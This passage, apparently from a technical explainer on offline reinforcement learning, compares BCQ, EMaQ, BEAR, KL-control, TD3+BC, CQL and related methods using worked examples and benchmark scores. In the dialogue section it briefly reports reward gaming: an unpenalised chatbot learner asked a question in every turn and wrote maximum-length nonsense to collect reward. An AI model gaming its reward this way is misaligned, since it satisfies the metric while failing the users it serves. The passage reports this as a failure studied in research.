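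The weighted score isn't used in this choice. Suppose the three candidates above came up at run time and the first score in each pair was from Q₁. The policy would compare 10, 14 and 8.5 and take B, which the weighted score ranked last. The weight on the lower score still affects the choice indirectly, because it lowered the targets used to train Q₁. But if Q₁ overestimates an action's value and the other network doesn't, only the limited set of candidates protects against choosing that action at run time.

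Published implementations of BCQ differ in ways that can affect results. Tianshou, another open-source library, uses 10 candidates in the training target and 100 at run time, and DI-engine also uses 100 at run time. Tianshou applies the perturbation network when the policy acts, but not to the candidates in the training target. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) used d3rlpy's settings, with 100 candidates. The number of candidates determines how thoroughly BCQ searches the behaviour model's output for actions with high Q-values.

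The table separates the settings that determine which actions BCQ can consider from those that only change how it scores them.

| Setting | Usual value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the latent vector | −0.5 to 0.5 | Tightens the restriction by keeping candidates close to typical outputs of the behaviour model |
| Number of candidates, n | 10 | Sets how much of the behaviour model's output the Q-values can choose from |
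| Largest adjustment, Φ | 0.05 | Loosens the restriction by a fixed amount |
| Weight on the lower score, λ | 0.75 | Lowers scores where the Q-networks disagree, but excludes no action |
| Speed of the target networks | 0.5% per step | Steadies the training targets, but excludes no action |

### Between imitation and Q-learning

The choice of n and Φ places BCQ somewhere between behaviour cloning and Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes the single action generated by the behaviour model. The Q-networks still train, but they don't affect which action is taken. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that training then estimates the value of the behaviour policy, provided the behaviour model is accurate.

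At the other extreme, Φ covers the whole action range and n grows without limit. The perturbation network can then turn any candidate into any permitted action, so the policy searches the whole range for the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this limit as Q-learning. The behaviour model no longer restricts the choice of action, so the false values of unrecorded actions can enter the target again. The weighted scores would still lower some of those values, as they do in TD3, but TD3 failed on narrow batches.

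If Φ stays at 0 as n increases, the policy instead approaches the best one that uses only actions the behaviour model can generate, as Ghasemipour and colleagues proved for finite problems with exact values. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning only if the model can generate every possible action.

Suppose the behaviour model generates an action worth 0 with probability 0.9 and an action worth 10 with probability 0.1. With one candidate, the average result is 1. With ten candidates, at least one is the better action 65% of the time, so the average rises to 6.5. With 100, it is almost exactly 10. A third action that the model never generates cannot be chosen, however many candidates are drawn and however high its false Q-value is.

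Ghasemipour and colleagues also proved that, under these ideal conditions, adding candidates never makes the policy worse. Neither condition holds in practice, because Q-values contain errors and a VAE can generate actions unlike any in the data. The best number of candidates is therefore finite and depends on how accurate the behaviour model is.

### BCQ for a fixed list of actions

BCQ needs much of this machinery only because the actions are continuous. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) adapts BCQ to problems with a fixed list of actions, such as Atari games. The behaviour model can then give a probability for every action, so the algorithm needs no latent vectors, random candidates or perturbation network.

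The discrete behaviour model, written G, is a behaviour-cloning network. Training raises the probability it gives to the recorded action by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. An action a stays available in state s only if

G(a|s) / max G(â|s) > τ,

where the maximum is the probability of the likeliest action in that state. Fujimoto and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.3. (This τ has nothing to do with the speed of the target networks.)

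Suppose the four actions in some state have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by the largest, 0.5, gives 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Only the last ratio is below the threshold of 0.3, so the rule removes only the fourth action.

The Q-values then choose among the remaining actions. In place of the weighted minimum, discrete BCQ uses double Q-learning, so the current Q-network picks the next action and the target network supplies its value. Suppose they rate the four actions as follows:

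| Action | Probability | Relative to the likeliest | Current network | Target network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2, removed | 12 | 11 |

Discrete BCQ picks action 2. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6.5 = 7.44. Without the threshold, it would pick action 4, and the target would be 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89, even if action 4 is worth much less. In the discrete version, the threshold enforces the restriction, while double Q-learning only moderates the value estimates. The same threshold applies when the policy chooses actions.

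Dividing by the highest probability adapts the rule to each state. A fixed minimum probability of 0.3 would have left only action 1 in this example, and no actions in a state with four equally likely ones. The relative rule always keeps at least the most likely action, and it keeps all 18 actions of an Atari game if they are equally likely.

The threshold also determines where the policy can depart from common practice. If the most likely action has a probability above about 77%, no other action can pass, so the policy must choose it. With just two actions, such as giving or withholding a diuretic, the less common one remains available if its probability is above 23%. In the two states where Lee and colleagues' policy went against most physicians, giving the drug had a relative probability of about 0.5, so it would pass.

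At τ = 0, every action with a positive probability is available and the algorithm becomes Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, only the most likely action remains and the algorithm imitates the recorded behaviour. The threshold has to be tuned, and *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) tries values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a simulated sepsis task. The restriction also depends on how confident the behaviour model is. Fujimoto and colleagues penalise large outputs in the layer that produces the probabilities, which discourages the model from giving nearly all the probability to one action.

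Discrete BCQ is stricter than the exact rule in one respect, because it can remove actions that the batch contains. This helps in the earlier example, where a harmful action happened to give a reward of +10 the one time it appeared. That action's relative probability is about 0.01, so if the behaviour model is accurate, discrete BCQ removes it and takes the other action.

The discrete version is also looser, because the behaviour model generalises between states. It may give an action a high probability in a state where nobody took it, if people often took it in states that the network represents similarly. Its threshold can also allow an action with very few records in a rarely visited state, as BCQL's threshold can in the combination-lock test.

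## What BCQ achieved and which of its parts matter

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They used the final buffer, concurrent and imitation datasets on which DDPG had failed, and kept BCQ's settings the same throughout. They compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN that divides each motor's range into ten levels, and two forms of behaviour cloning. One form was an ordinary network that outputs a single action per state, and the other was BCQ's behaviour model used without Q-values.

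BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset, and its value estimates stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and DQN. It beat every other method except on the expert data, where cloning did best. This is unsurprising, because when the recorded actions are already very good, choosing among candidates by Q-value can only introduce mistakes. On the other datasets, BCQ's lead over its own behaviour model suggests that the Q-values and the perturbation network improved performance.

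The behaviour policy is easy to beat in some of these tests, because its score is the average return of the episodes in the batch. In the final buffer experiment, those episodes come from a whole training run, including the early part when the agent had learned little, and heavy noise was added to every action. Agarwal and colleagues later found that TD3, which does not restrict its actions, did about as well as BCQ on data of this kind.

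### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

A fourth dataset, which Fujimoto and colleagues call *imperfect demonstrations*, suits BCQ better than the others. An expert policy controlled the robot but took a completely random action 30% of the time. Its other actions, motor commands between −1 and 1, had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 added to them. The batch held only 100,000 transitions, a tenth as many as the final buffer batch or the imitation batch.

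DDPG, DQN and both forms of cloning did poorly. BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrator and needed few training steps to do so.

Ordinary cloning struggles here, probably because a network that minimises squared error learns the average recorded action. As a rough example, if 70% of the actions are an expert command of 0.8 and the other 30% are random and average 0, the network learns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56, so every movement is about 30% too weak. A model that samples actions in their recorded proportions avoids this, but it also repeats the random actions.

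BCQ can use rewards to avoid both problems. If its behaviour model reproduced the mixture accurately, the chance that all ten candidates were random actions would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. BCQ would therefore nearly always have a candidate close to the expert's action to select using its Q-values, and the batch would contain enough random actions to show that they tend to lead to low returns.

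BCQ was compared with the demonstrator's noisy performance, so it could score higher by removing the noise, without finding better actions than the expert's.

### Instability on HalfCheetah

BCQ never failed in these tests with its published settings, but with slightly different ones, its value estimates became unstable in some runs of the concurrent experiment on HalfCheetah after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the behaviour model had started to produce actions unlike those in the data. They suggest training the model for longer or replacing the plain VAE with a better model.

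The robot still performed well in these runs, which the researchers attributed to the part of BCQ that resembles behavioural cloning. Even when the Q-values were wrong, the policy had to choose from the behaviour model's candidates. This is reassuring, but the protection depends on most of those candidates being reasonable actions, and it would be much weaker with a batch full of poor decisions.

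### The single-policy Atari test

Later in 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues tested the discrete version of BCQ on nine Atari games. They wanted data like that from a real system, which often runs one policy for a fixed period. For each game, they trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, stopped training, and had it play another 10 million steps to create the batch. The agent took random actions 20% of the time in 80% of episodes, and 0.1% of the time in the rest.

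They then trained five algorithms on each batch, using four times as many updates as the online agent had received:

- DQN, QR-DQN and REM did poorly. QR-DQN was the best of the three, but it generally did worse than the behaviour policy with its random actions included.
- KL-Control, which penalises departures from an estimate of the behaviour policy, often started well and then collapsed as its values diverged downwards. It did well on Enduro and Seaquest, where they didn't diverge.
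- BCQ had the best results in all nine games. On most of them, however, it only matched the online DQN playing without random actions.

QR-DQN and REM beat the best recorded policy on most games in Agarwal and colleagues' study, where the data came from a whole training history. Here the data came from one mediocre policy, and the two algorithms couldn't match it, which is good evidence that their earlier success depended on varied data.

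Fujimoto and colleagues describe BCQ's result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true batch reinforcement learning, and attribute it to the limited exploration in the data. The filter's threshold offers a more specific explanation, although this is an inference from their settings and not something they tested. If both kinds of episode last equally long, the share of random actions is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.1602, or about 16%.

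DQN spreads its random choices evenly over the available actions. In a game with four actions, each is chosen at random about 4% of the time, and the agent's usual action is chosen about 88% of the time in total. Each of the other actions therefore has a relative probability of 0.04/0.88, or about 0.05. In a game with 18 actions, the figure is about 0.01. BCQ's threshold was 0.3, so an accurate behaviour model would rule out all but the usual action, whatever the Q-values were.

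This would produce exactly the policy that Fujimoto and colleagues observed on most games, which was the original DQN without its random actions. Those actions would pass the threshold only if they made up more than 63% of all choices in a game with four actions, or more than 89% in a game with 18.

The behaviour model is not perfectly accurate, which leaves some room for improvement. If the DQN agent switches between two actions on screens that look almost the same, the model may give both a high probability, and BCQ can then choose between them by Q-value. Plain behaviour cloning was not among the five algorithms, so we can't tell from the test how much the Q-values contributed. A policy that always took the behaviour model's most likely action might have scored nearly as well.

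### Atari data from many policies

More varied data should leave discrete BCQ with more actions to choose from. Using Agarwal and colleagues' data, Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this on 46 games in *RL Unplugged*. They chose each algorithm's settings on nine games and used the same settings on the other 37.

BCQ's median score matched or exceeded that of the best policy in the data. Behaviour cloning did badly, so BCQ did more than imitate here. But REM and IQN, a relative of QR-DQN, also matched the best recorded policy, and on the 37 games the unrestricted algorithms were competitive with BCQ or better.

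Gulcehre and colleagues also tested BCQ on the nine games with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best was 0.5, which is stricter than the earlier default of 0.3. With a threshold of 0, BCQ is the same as DQN, which did worse. The filter therefore helped DQN even with 50 million transitions from each training run, although other changes to DQN helped about as much.

### BCQ on the D4RL benchmark

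Early researchers in offline learning mostly made their own datasets, so their results were hard to compare. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published *D4RL*, a common set of tasks, and tested BCQ on it using BCQ's original code and default settings. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

There are four main kinds of data for each of the three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Random* data comes from an untrained policy. *Medium* data comes from one partly trained policy, and *medium-replay* data is everything that policy experienced while training to that level. *Medium-expert* data is an equal mixture of medium and expert behaviour. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three robots.

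| Data | BCQ | Behaviour cloning | SAC trained offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.9 | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Medium | 49.4 | 23.9 | −0.9 |
| Medium-replay | 28.8 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Medium-expert | 77.7 | 51.4 | 1.1 |

SAC, which doesn't restrict its choice of actions, learned almost nothing from the three kinds of data from trained policies. BCQ did far better on all of them and also beat cloning on average. On random data, SAC did better than BCQ, mainly because of HalfCheetah, where SAC scored 30.5 and BCQ scored 2.2.

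BCQ's actual return on that HalfCheetah dataset was −1.3, compared with 12,135 for the expert. Because the reward is based on speed, a return this close to zero suggests that the robot hardly moved. The clipped latent vector may be the reason. When the recorded actions are pure noise, a decoder can learn little except the average action, which is close to no movement, and clipping keeps its outputs near that average. This explanation is also an inference, but cloning had a similar return of −17.9.

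BCQ's results on other tasks were more uneven. On a simulated hand with 24 joints, it scored 68.9 at twirling a pen after training on 25 human demonstrations, against 34.4 for cloning. On the hand's other three tasks, it scored about 0 with human data. With expert data, it beat cloning at opening a door (99.0 against 34.9) but did much worse at picking up and moving a ball (41.6 against 101.3).

BCQ also did worse than cloning in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to put several objects into the right positions. BCQ scored 8.1, 18.9 and 8.1 on three datasets of human demonstrations, and cloning scored 33.8, 33.8 and 47.5. So BCQ doesn't reliably imitate when imitation is best, although in principle it can.

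BCQ did not lead the benchmark even in 2020. CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions instead of excluding them, averaged 60.5 on the medium data and 90.7 on the medium-expert data. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses both datasets for the same three robots.

Gulcehre and colleagues could not make the continuous version of BCQ perform well on a set of harder tasks in which a simulated human or rodent finds its way using camera images, so they left it out of those results. They say they don't know whether the problem was the algorithm or a crucial detail missing from their implementation.

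### How far the perturbation network should reach

BCQ combines several restrictions and adjustments, so its overall scores don't show which of them matter. In the original paper, Fujimoto and colleagues used the imitation data, in which every action comes from an expert, to test different values of Φ, the most the perturbation network can change a candidate action.

Returns fell clearly and value estimates became less stable as Φ increased. Extrapolation error should have this effect, since a larger Φ lets the policy choose actions further from the data.

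The test supports keeping Φ small on expert data, but it can't show how small Φ should be elsewhere, because almost any departure from an expert's action is likely to be a mistake, even with perfect data on what happens next. With a mediocre behaviour policy, a larger Φ might allow useful improvements. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend a value large enough for the policy to learn from exploratory actions when the data includes them.

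Their paper has no similar test of the number of candidates, the clipping of the latent vector or the weight λ on the lower Q-value. It does test whether something simpler could replace the behaviour model. They trained groups of four and ten Q-networks on Hopper's expert data, along with a policy that chose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. If disagreement measured uncertainty perfectly, this policy would copy the expert, because the data contain only the expert's actions.

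The value estimates became stable, but the policies strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. This suggests that BCQ's penalty for disagreement would not be enough without the behaviour model, at least with groups of this size. It is also another case where stable values did not mean a good policy.

### EMaQ: removing the perturbation network

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked whether BCQ needs the perturbation network at all. If the behaviour model is accurate, drawing more samples should find the same good actions without moving any candidate away from the data. Their method, Expected-Max Q-Learning (EMaQ), draws N candidate actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The exact form of its update is

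Q(s,a) ← r + γ E[max Q(s′,aᵢ)],

where the maximum runs over N actions a₁ to a_N drawn from the behaviour model, and E averages over the possible next states and over the random draws.

For finite problems, repeating this update provably leads to the same Q-values from any starting point. These are the true values of the policy that draws N candidate actions and takes the best. The theory therefore accounts for the number of candidates, whereas the guarantees for the original batch-constrained rule assume that the learner can compare every recorded action.

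The remaining question is how much a limited N costs. Let Δ(s,N) be the difference between the value of the best action the behaviour model can generate in state s and the average value of the best of N draws. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that EMaQ's values fall short of the best possible under this restriction by at most

γ/(1 − γ) × the largest Δ(s,N) in any state.

In the earlier example, the behaviour model generates an action worth 10 with probability 0.1 and an action worth 0 otherwise. All N draws miss the better action with probability 0.9ᴺ, so Δ = 10 × 0.9ᴺ. With ten candidates, Δ is about 3.5 and the bound is about 345 when γ = 0.99, which is useless for values between 0 and 10. With 100 candidates, Δ is about 0.0003 and the bound is about 0.03. The number of candidates needed depends on how often the behaviour policy takes good actions, and Ghasemipour and colleagues propose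 measuring the difficulty of an offline problem by how fast Δ shrinks as N grows.

N also limits how far the policy can move from the data. The policy can only choose from the N actions drawn from the behaviour model, so it can't take any action more than N times as often as the model generates it. With N = 5, an action that makes up 1% of the model's output can make up at most 5% of the policy's choices.

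### A better behaviour model

Without a perturbation network, EMaQ depends heavily on its behaviour model. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the VAE with an *autoregressive* model, which chooses an action one component at a time. For a robot with six motors, it picks the first motor's command, then the second given the first, and so on. It divides each motor's range into 40 intervals and learns a probability for each.

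In the driving example, such a model can split nearly all the probability evenly between the intervals around −0.8 and 0.8, leaving almost none for those in between, which the VAE could not do. It is slower, however, because it generates each component in turn and EMaQ needs many samples.

EMaQ also trains eight Q-networks instead of BCQ's two. It scores each candidate action by the lowest of the eight values, both in training and when the policy acts.

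Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the number of candidates, N, from 5 to 400 on D4RL's robot data. On many datasets, performance rose with N, as the theory predicts. On medium-expert data, performance tended to fall at larger N, and they think errors in the Q-values may be the reason.

Five candidate actions were often enough for EMaQ to improve greatly on the behaviour model and to match or beat earlier published results. On the random HalfCheetah data, where BCQ had a return of −1.3 in Fu and colleagues' tests, taking the best of five random actions at every step raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000. A behaviour model fitted to the data could evidently produce the actions that EMaQ needed, but BCQ's version with default settings didn't produce them.

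EMaQ's scores dropped considerably when it used a VAE like BCQ's as its behaviour model, and they no longer rose steadily with N on any dataset. Yet the VAE and EMaQ's usual behaviour model performed almost equally well when each controlled the robots alone. A model rarely produces a strange action when it is sampled once per step, but taking the best of many samples can pick out its rare mistakes. Someone choosing a behaviour model by how well it imitates could therefore miss a difference that affects EMaQ's scores.

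### How well BCQ's scores replicate

Ghasemipour and colleagues also reran BCQ with the autoregressive model and tried five values of Φ from 0.005 to 0.5. The table compares their results with Fu and colleagues' scores for the same tasks. The last column gives the number of candidates that worked best for EMaQ. The ant is a four-legged robot that must reach a goal in a maze.

| Task and dataset | BCQ, Fu and colleagues | BCQ, Ghasemipour and colleagues | EMaQ | Best N |
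|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 8.1 | 26.5 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen, partial | 18.9 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 8.1 | 65.5 | 70.8 | 8 |
| Ant in a small maze, fixed start and goal | 78.9 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Ant in a small maze, varied starts and goals | 55.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 50 |
| Hand twirling a pen, half imitated data | 44.0 | 43.8 | 27.9 | 128 |

The two sets of BCQ scores are close on the pen task but very different on the kitchen tasks. A better behaviour model may explain much of the improvement on the kitchen tasks, but something else must also have affected the scores, because the score on one of the small mazes fell from 78.9 to 25.5. The reruns also used eight Q-networks, trained the behaviour model in advance and reported the best of several settings. Scores in the small mazes also varied between runs, with a spread of about 20 points either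 way. A single published score for BCQ is therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm can do on a task.

EMaQ beat the rerun BCQ on five of these six tasks, so the perturbation network does not seem necessary when the behaviour model is good. The pen task is an unexplained exception. The best number of candidates ranged from 8 to 128, and Ghasemipour and colleagues found it by running the policies in the simulator. Someone with only the batch would have to guess this number, much as BCQ's users have to guess Φ.

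Neither EMaQ nor the rerun BCQ solved the larger ant mazes. EMaQ scored 0 on all four datasets and BCQ scored at most 3.5, although CQL had reached 61.2 on one of them in Fu and colleagues' tests. The learner has to join parts of different recorded routes to reach the goal in these mazes. BCQ averaged 23.8 over the six mazes in the 2020 benchmark, far below the 80.8 that Yue and colleagues later reached with layer normalisation.

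## Stricter and looser ways of staying close to the data

BCQ sometimes stays so close to the recorded actions that it learns little beyond them. After training on random data, its HalfCheetah agent hardly moved, and on most of the single-policy Atari games it only matched the policy that generated the data, with that policy's random actions removed. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the kind of restriction BCQ applies, which they argue keeps the learned policy near the behaviour policy's whole distribution of actions, so a good action that was rare in the data stays rare. They propose restricting only which actions a policy may take, not how often it takes them.

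An invented state with three actions shows the difference:

| Action | Share of the records | True value | Q-network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| C | none | −10 | 20 |

An unrestricted learner takes C. A policy that matches the recorded frequencies takes B a tenth of the time and earns 1 on average. A policy that may take any recorded action at any frequency takes B every time and earns 10.

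### Support constraints and BEAR

Kumar and colleagues call the looser rule a support constraint. It sets

π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε,

where π is the learned policy, β is the behaviour policy and ε is a small threshold. With ε = 0.05, the rule permits A and B in the example and excludes C.

"Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" also proves that the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error in fitting the Q-values, multiplied by a measure of how far the permitted policies can move from the data. The second is the loss from excluding good policies. Permitting more policies raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best restriction lies somewhere between imitating the data and allowing any policy. With γ = 0.99, the first term is multiplied by 9,900 and the second by 100, which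 makes the bound far too loose to certify a policy.

A small grid illustrates the trade-off. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy usually moves to the bottom right, with occasional random steps. Unrestricted Q-learning spread large errors from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones. Estimating only the behaviour policy's values reduced this spread but gave a poor route. The support constraint avoided most of the error and still found a good route.

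For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues turned the rule into an algorithm called BEAR. It trains an actor to choose actions with high Q-values while limiting the distance between the actor's actions and samples from a model of the behaviour policy. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x,x′) − 2 × average k(x,y) + average k(y,y′)

Here the x's are samples from the behaviour model, the y's are samples from the actor, and k is near 1 for two similar actions and near 0 for two distant ones. With unlimited samples, the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so limiting it would be a distribution constraint. BEAR uses only a handful of samples, too few to show how often each action occurs. In simulations with so few samples, the MMD between a bell-shaped distribution and a uniform one over the same range was about as low as the MMD between two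 sets of samples from the bell-shaped distribution. Four samples also worked slightly better than ten on the robots, as one would expect from this explanation.

Kumar and colleagues compared BEAR with BCQ and behaviour cloning on the same kinds of data on which they tested TD3:

- On data from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ by large margins. BCQ often did about as well as cloning.
- On random data, BEAR did well and BCQ did poorly.
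- On near-optimal data, both did well.

Of the methods tested, including TD3, only BEAR learned from all three kinds of data, although its performance sometimes declined in long runs. Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the MMD with a KL divergence, which compares how often the two policies take each action. With data from a partly trained policy, this version did worse on Hopper and Walker2d, even after careful tuning, but did well on HalfCheetah.

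The case for a support constraint depends on accurate values for rare recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues argue that a powerful network can fit the values wherever there are data, so an action's frequency should matter little once it is in the support. The tandem experiments cast doubt on this, at least for Atari, because networks there made large errors on actions that were rare in the data. A support constraint lets the policy take a rare action every time, so it relies heavily on those estimates. Giving rare actions more weight in training should help in theory, but it made little difference when Kumar and colleagues tried it with BEAR.

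### How many candidates are enough

BCQ with ten candidates constrains the policy's distribution, but candidate selection does not always do so. Without a perturbation network, n candidates let the policy take an action at most n times as often as the behaviour model generates it, so the policy's KL divergence from the model is at most log n, or about 2.3 for ten candidates. This bound loosens as n grows, until only the support matters, as Ghasemipour and colleagues prove for EMaQ.

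How many candidates this takes depends on how rare the good action is:

| Action's share of the model's output | Chance that ten candidates include it | Chance that 100 include it | Candidates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |

In a robot's 1,000-step episode, an action with a 5% share would be among ten candidates at only about 400 steps.

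Sampling is much less likely to find a good action when that action needs several motors to do something unusual together. If each of six motors must independently land in a particular tenth of its usual range, one candidate in a million succeeds. Kumar and colleagues make this point in defence of BEAR's actor, which searches for high-valued actions instead of depending on the samples to include one. In some of their experiments, relying on samples alone led to worse policies. BCQ's perturbation network also searches for higher-valued actions, but over a much shorter distance.

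EMaQ did far better than BCQ on the random HalfCheetah data with only five candidates, so the number of candidates probably wasn't the main reason BCQ failed on random data. BCQ also doesn't always just imitate when the data come from a mediocre policy, since it clearly beat behavior cloning on the medium data in Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

### Penalties for departing from the data

Instead of excluding actions, a learner can subtract a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. KL-control maximises

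expected reward / c − KL(learned policy ‖ behaviour model),

where a larger c makes the penalty matter more. For a single decision, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to β(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/c). In the three-action example, B gets 23% of the choices with c = 10 and 94% with c = 2. C gets none, provided the behaviour model gives it a probability of exactly 0.

A learned model may give C a small probability. If that probability is 0.1% and c is 2, C's false value of 20 outweighs the penalty and raises C's share to 58%. A larger false value would raise it further. A support threshold of 5% would still exclude C. BCQ would choose C whenever it was among the candidates, but with ten candidates that would happen only 1% of the time, however large the false value.

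*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) tested KL-control on chatbots. The state was the conversation so far, and each action was the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The batch held 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The rewards came from signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and laughter, and from whether the bot asked questions.

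They used a language model trained on much more text instead of a behaviour model fitted to this small batch. The penalty compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. If the language model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.0001, the second needs a reward about 8.5 × c higher to be as attractive as the first.

Ninety paid workers then talked to the new chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The totals, out of 35, were:

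| Method | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Discrete variant of BCQ | 10.58 |
| Q-learning without a penalty | 11.91 |
| KL-control, three versions | 13.98 to 14.67 |

The unpenalised learner collected reward easily by asking a question in every turn and always using the maximum length. Many of its sentences made no sense. The learner trained with KL-control produced more realistic language and became more cheerful and polite.

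The BCQ variant sampled words from the language model and chose the one with the highest Q-value. Jaques and colleagues attribute its low score to training that moved the Q-network away from realistic language. Its estimates for realistic words became unreliable, so choosing the word with the highest estimate produced nearly random text. They caution that their variant left out BCQ's perturbation network, which can adjust a motor command but not a word. Scott Fujimoto, BCQ's first author, had approved the adaptation.

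The study is good evidence that a penalty can prevent this kind of reward-seeking nonsense, but weaker evidence that KL-control made the chatbots better at conversation. The new chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the original language model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. The ranking of the two methods also reversed on the single-policy Atari data.

A simpler penalty works for continuous actions. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fujimoto and Gu changed only the actor's objective in TD3. Their method, TD3+BC, maximises

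α × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action, π(s) is the actor's action, and the Q-values are divided by their typical size. They reported that this one change matched the best offline algorithms of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for teaching because it puts the whole trade-off between higher value and closeness to the data in one line.

With α = 3, if the rescaled Q-value rises by 0.1 per unit of movement, the best action is 0.15 away from the average recorded action. If it wrongly rises by 0.5 per unit, the best action is 0.75 away. BCQ's perturbation network would stop at 0.05 in both cases.

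Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) varied this weight, α, on nine robot datasets in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*. TD3+BC averaged 66.6 points when α was at most 3, 41.9 when it was above 3 and up to 20, and 19.3 when it was above 20 and up to 80. In the last range, two thirds of the results were below 20 points.

They then divided the movement away from the data among four actors. The first stays near the recorded actions, each later one stays near the actor before it, and only the last controls the robot. This chain averaged 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4 in the same three ranges. An unrecorded action can do harm in the training targets or when the robot carries it out, and the chain uses a different actor for each. The first actor, which supplies the actions for the training targets, stays closer to the data than TD3+BC's actor does, while the last actor moves further from the data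 than TD3+BC's.

The chain may not be essential. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues tied every later actor to the first one instead of to its predecessor, and the average score was about the same. The gain may come mainly from using actions closer to the data in the targets and actions further from it at run time.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

CQL leaves the policy free to choose any action and changes the Q-values instead. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

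α × [log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions a′, and a is the recorded action. Minimising the first part pushes down the highest estimates, and the second part pushes up the estimates for recorded actions. In the three-action example, more than 99.9% of the downward pressure falls on C at first, because its estimate is the highest. No recorded transition pushes C back up, so its value falls until it is no longer attractive.

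The penalty can also make the policy imitate the data again. The penalty alone is smallest when exp Q is proportional to how often each action occurs in the data, which would give A a higher value than B because A is nine times as common. The weight α therefore has to be large enough to lower C's value but small enough to keep B's value above A's.

Another approach lowers a value according to how uncertain it is, using the disagreement among several Q-networks as the measure. When BCQ's developers tried this, it stabilised the values but didn't keep the policy close to the expert's actions. A later method, SAC-N, uses the lowest of N estimates in its target:

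r + γ [min Qᵢ(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

The last term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Chenreddy and Delage note that SAC-N often needs a large N to work reliably.

The example shows why. Suppose the networks' estimates for C scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and those for B scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten estimates averages about 12.3 for C and 9.7 for B, so C still scores higher. With 100 networks, the averages are about 7.5 and 9.5, so B scores higher. If all the networks overrate C by the same amount, adding more does not correct the error. EDAC, a variant of SAC-N, therefore trains the networks to differ in how their values change with the action.

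Taking each action's lowest estimate separately can also be too pessimistic. Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 4, another estimates them as 4 and 10, and the policy takes each action half the time. SAC-N estimates the policy's value as 4, although each network's own estimate is 7. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of action values. The policy's value is the lowest average that any one combination gives, which is 7 here. They can also generate the set from a single network with a random input, which avoids training a large group of networks.

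Zhang and colleagues use only two Q-networks and the lower bound

average of the two − β × half their difference.

The method sets β = 1, which makes the lower bound equal to the lower of the two values. BCQ's weighted score is the same formula with β = 0.5. The method moves the policy's action a limited distance in the direction that raises the lower bound, and uses the adjusted action both in the training targets and when improving the policy. This resembles BCQ's perturbation network, but it starts from the current policy's action and accounts for disagreement between the networks.

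### Learning values without unrecorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the Q-network about an unrecorded action during value learning. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate what the better recorded actions in a state are worth. Its loss is

w × (Q(s,a) − V(s))²,

where w is τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ otherwise. With τ above one half, recorded actions with high values pull harder than those with low values. The target for the Q-network is r + γV(s′), which involves no choice of next action.

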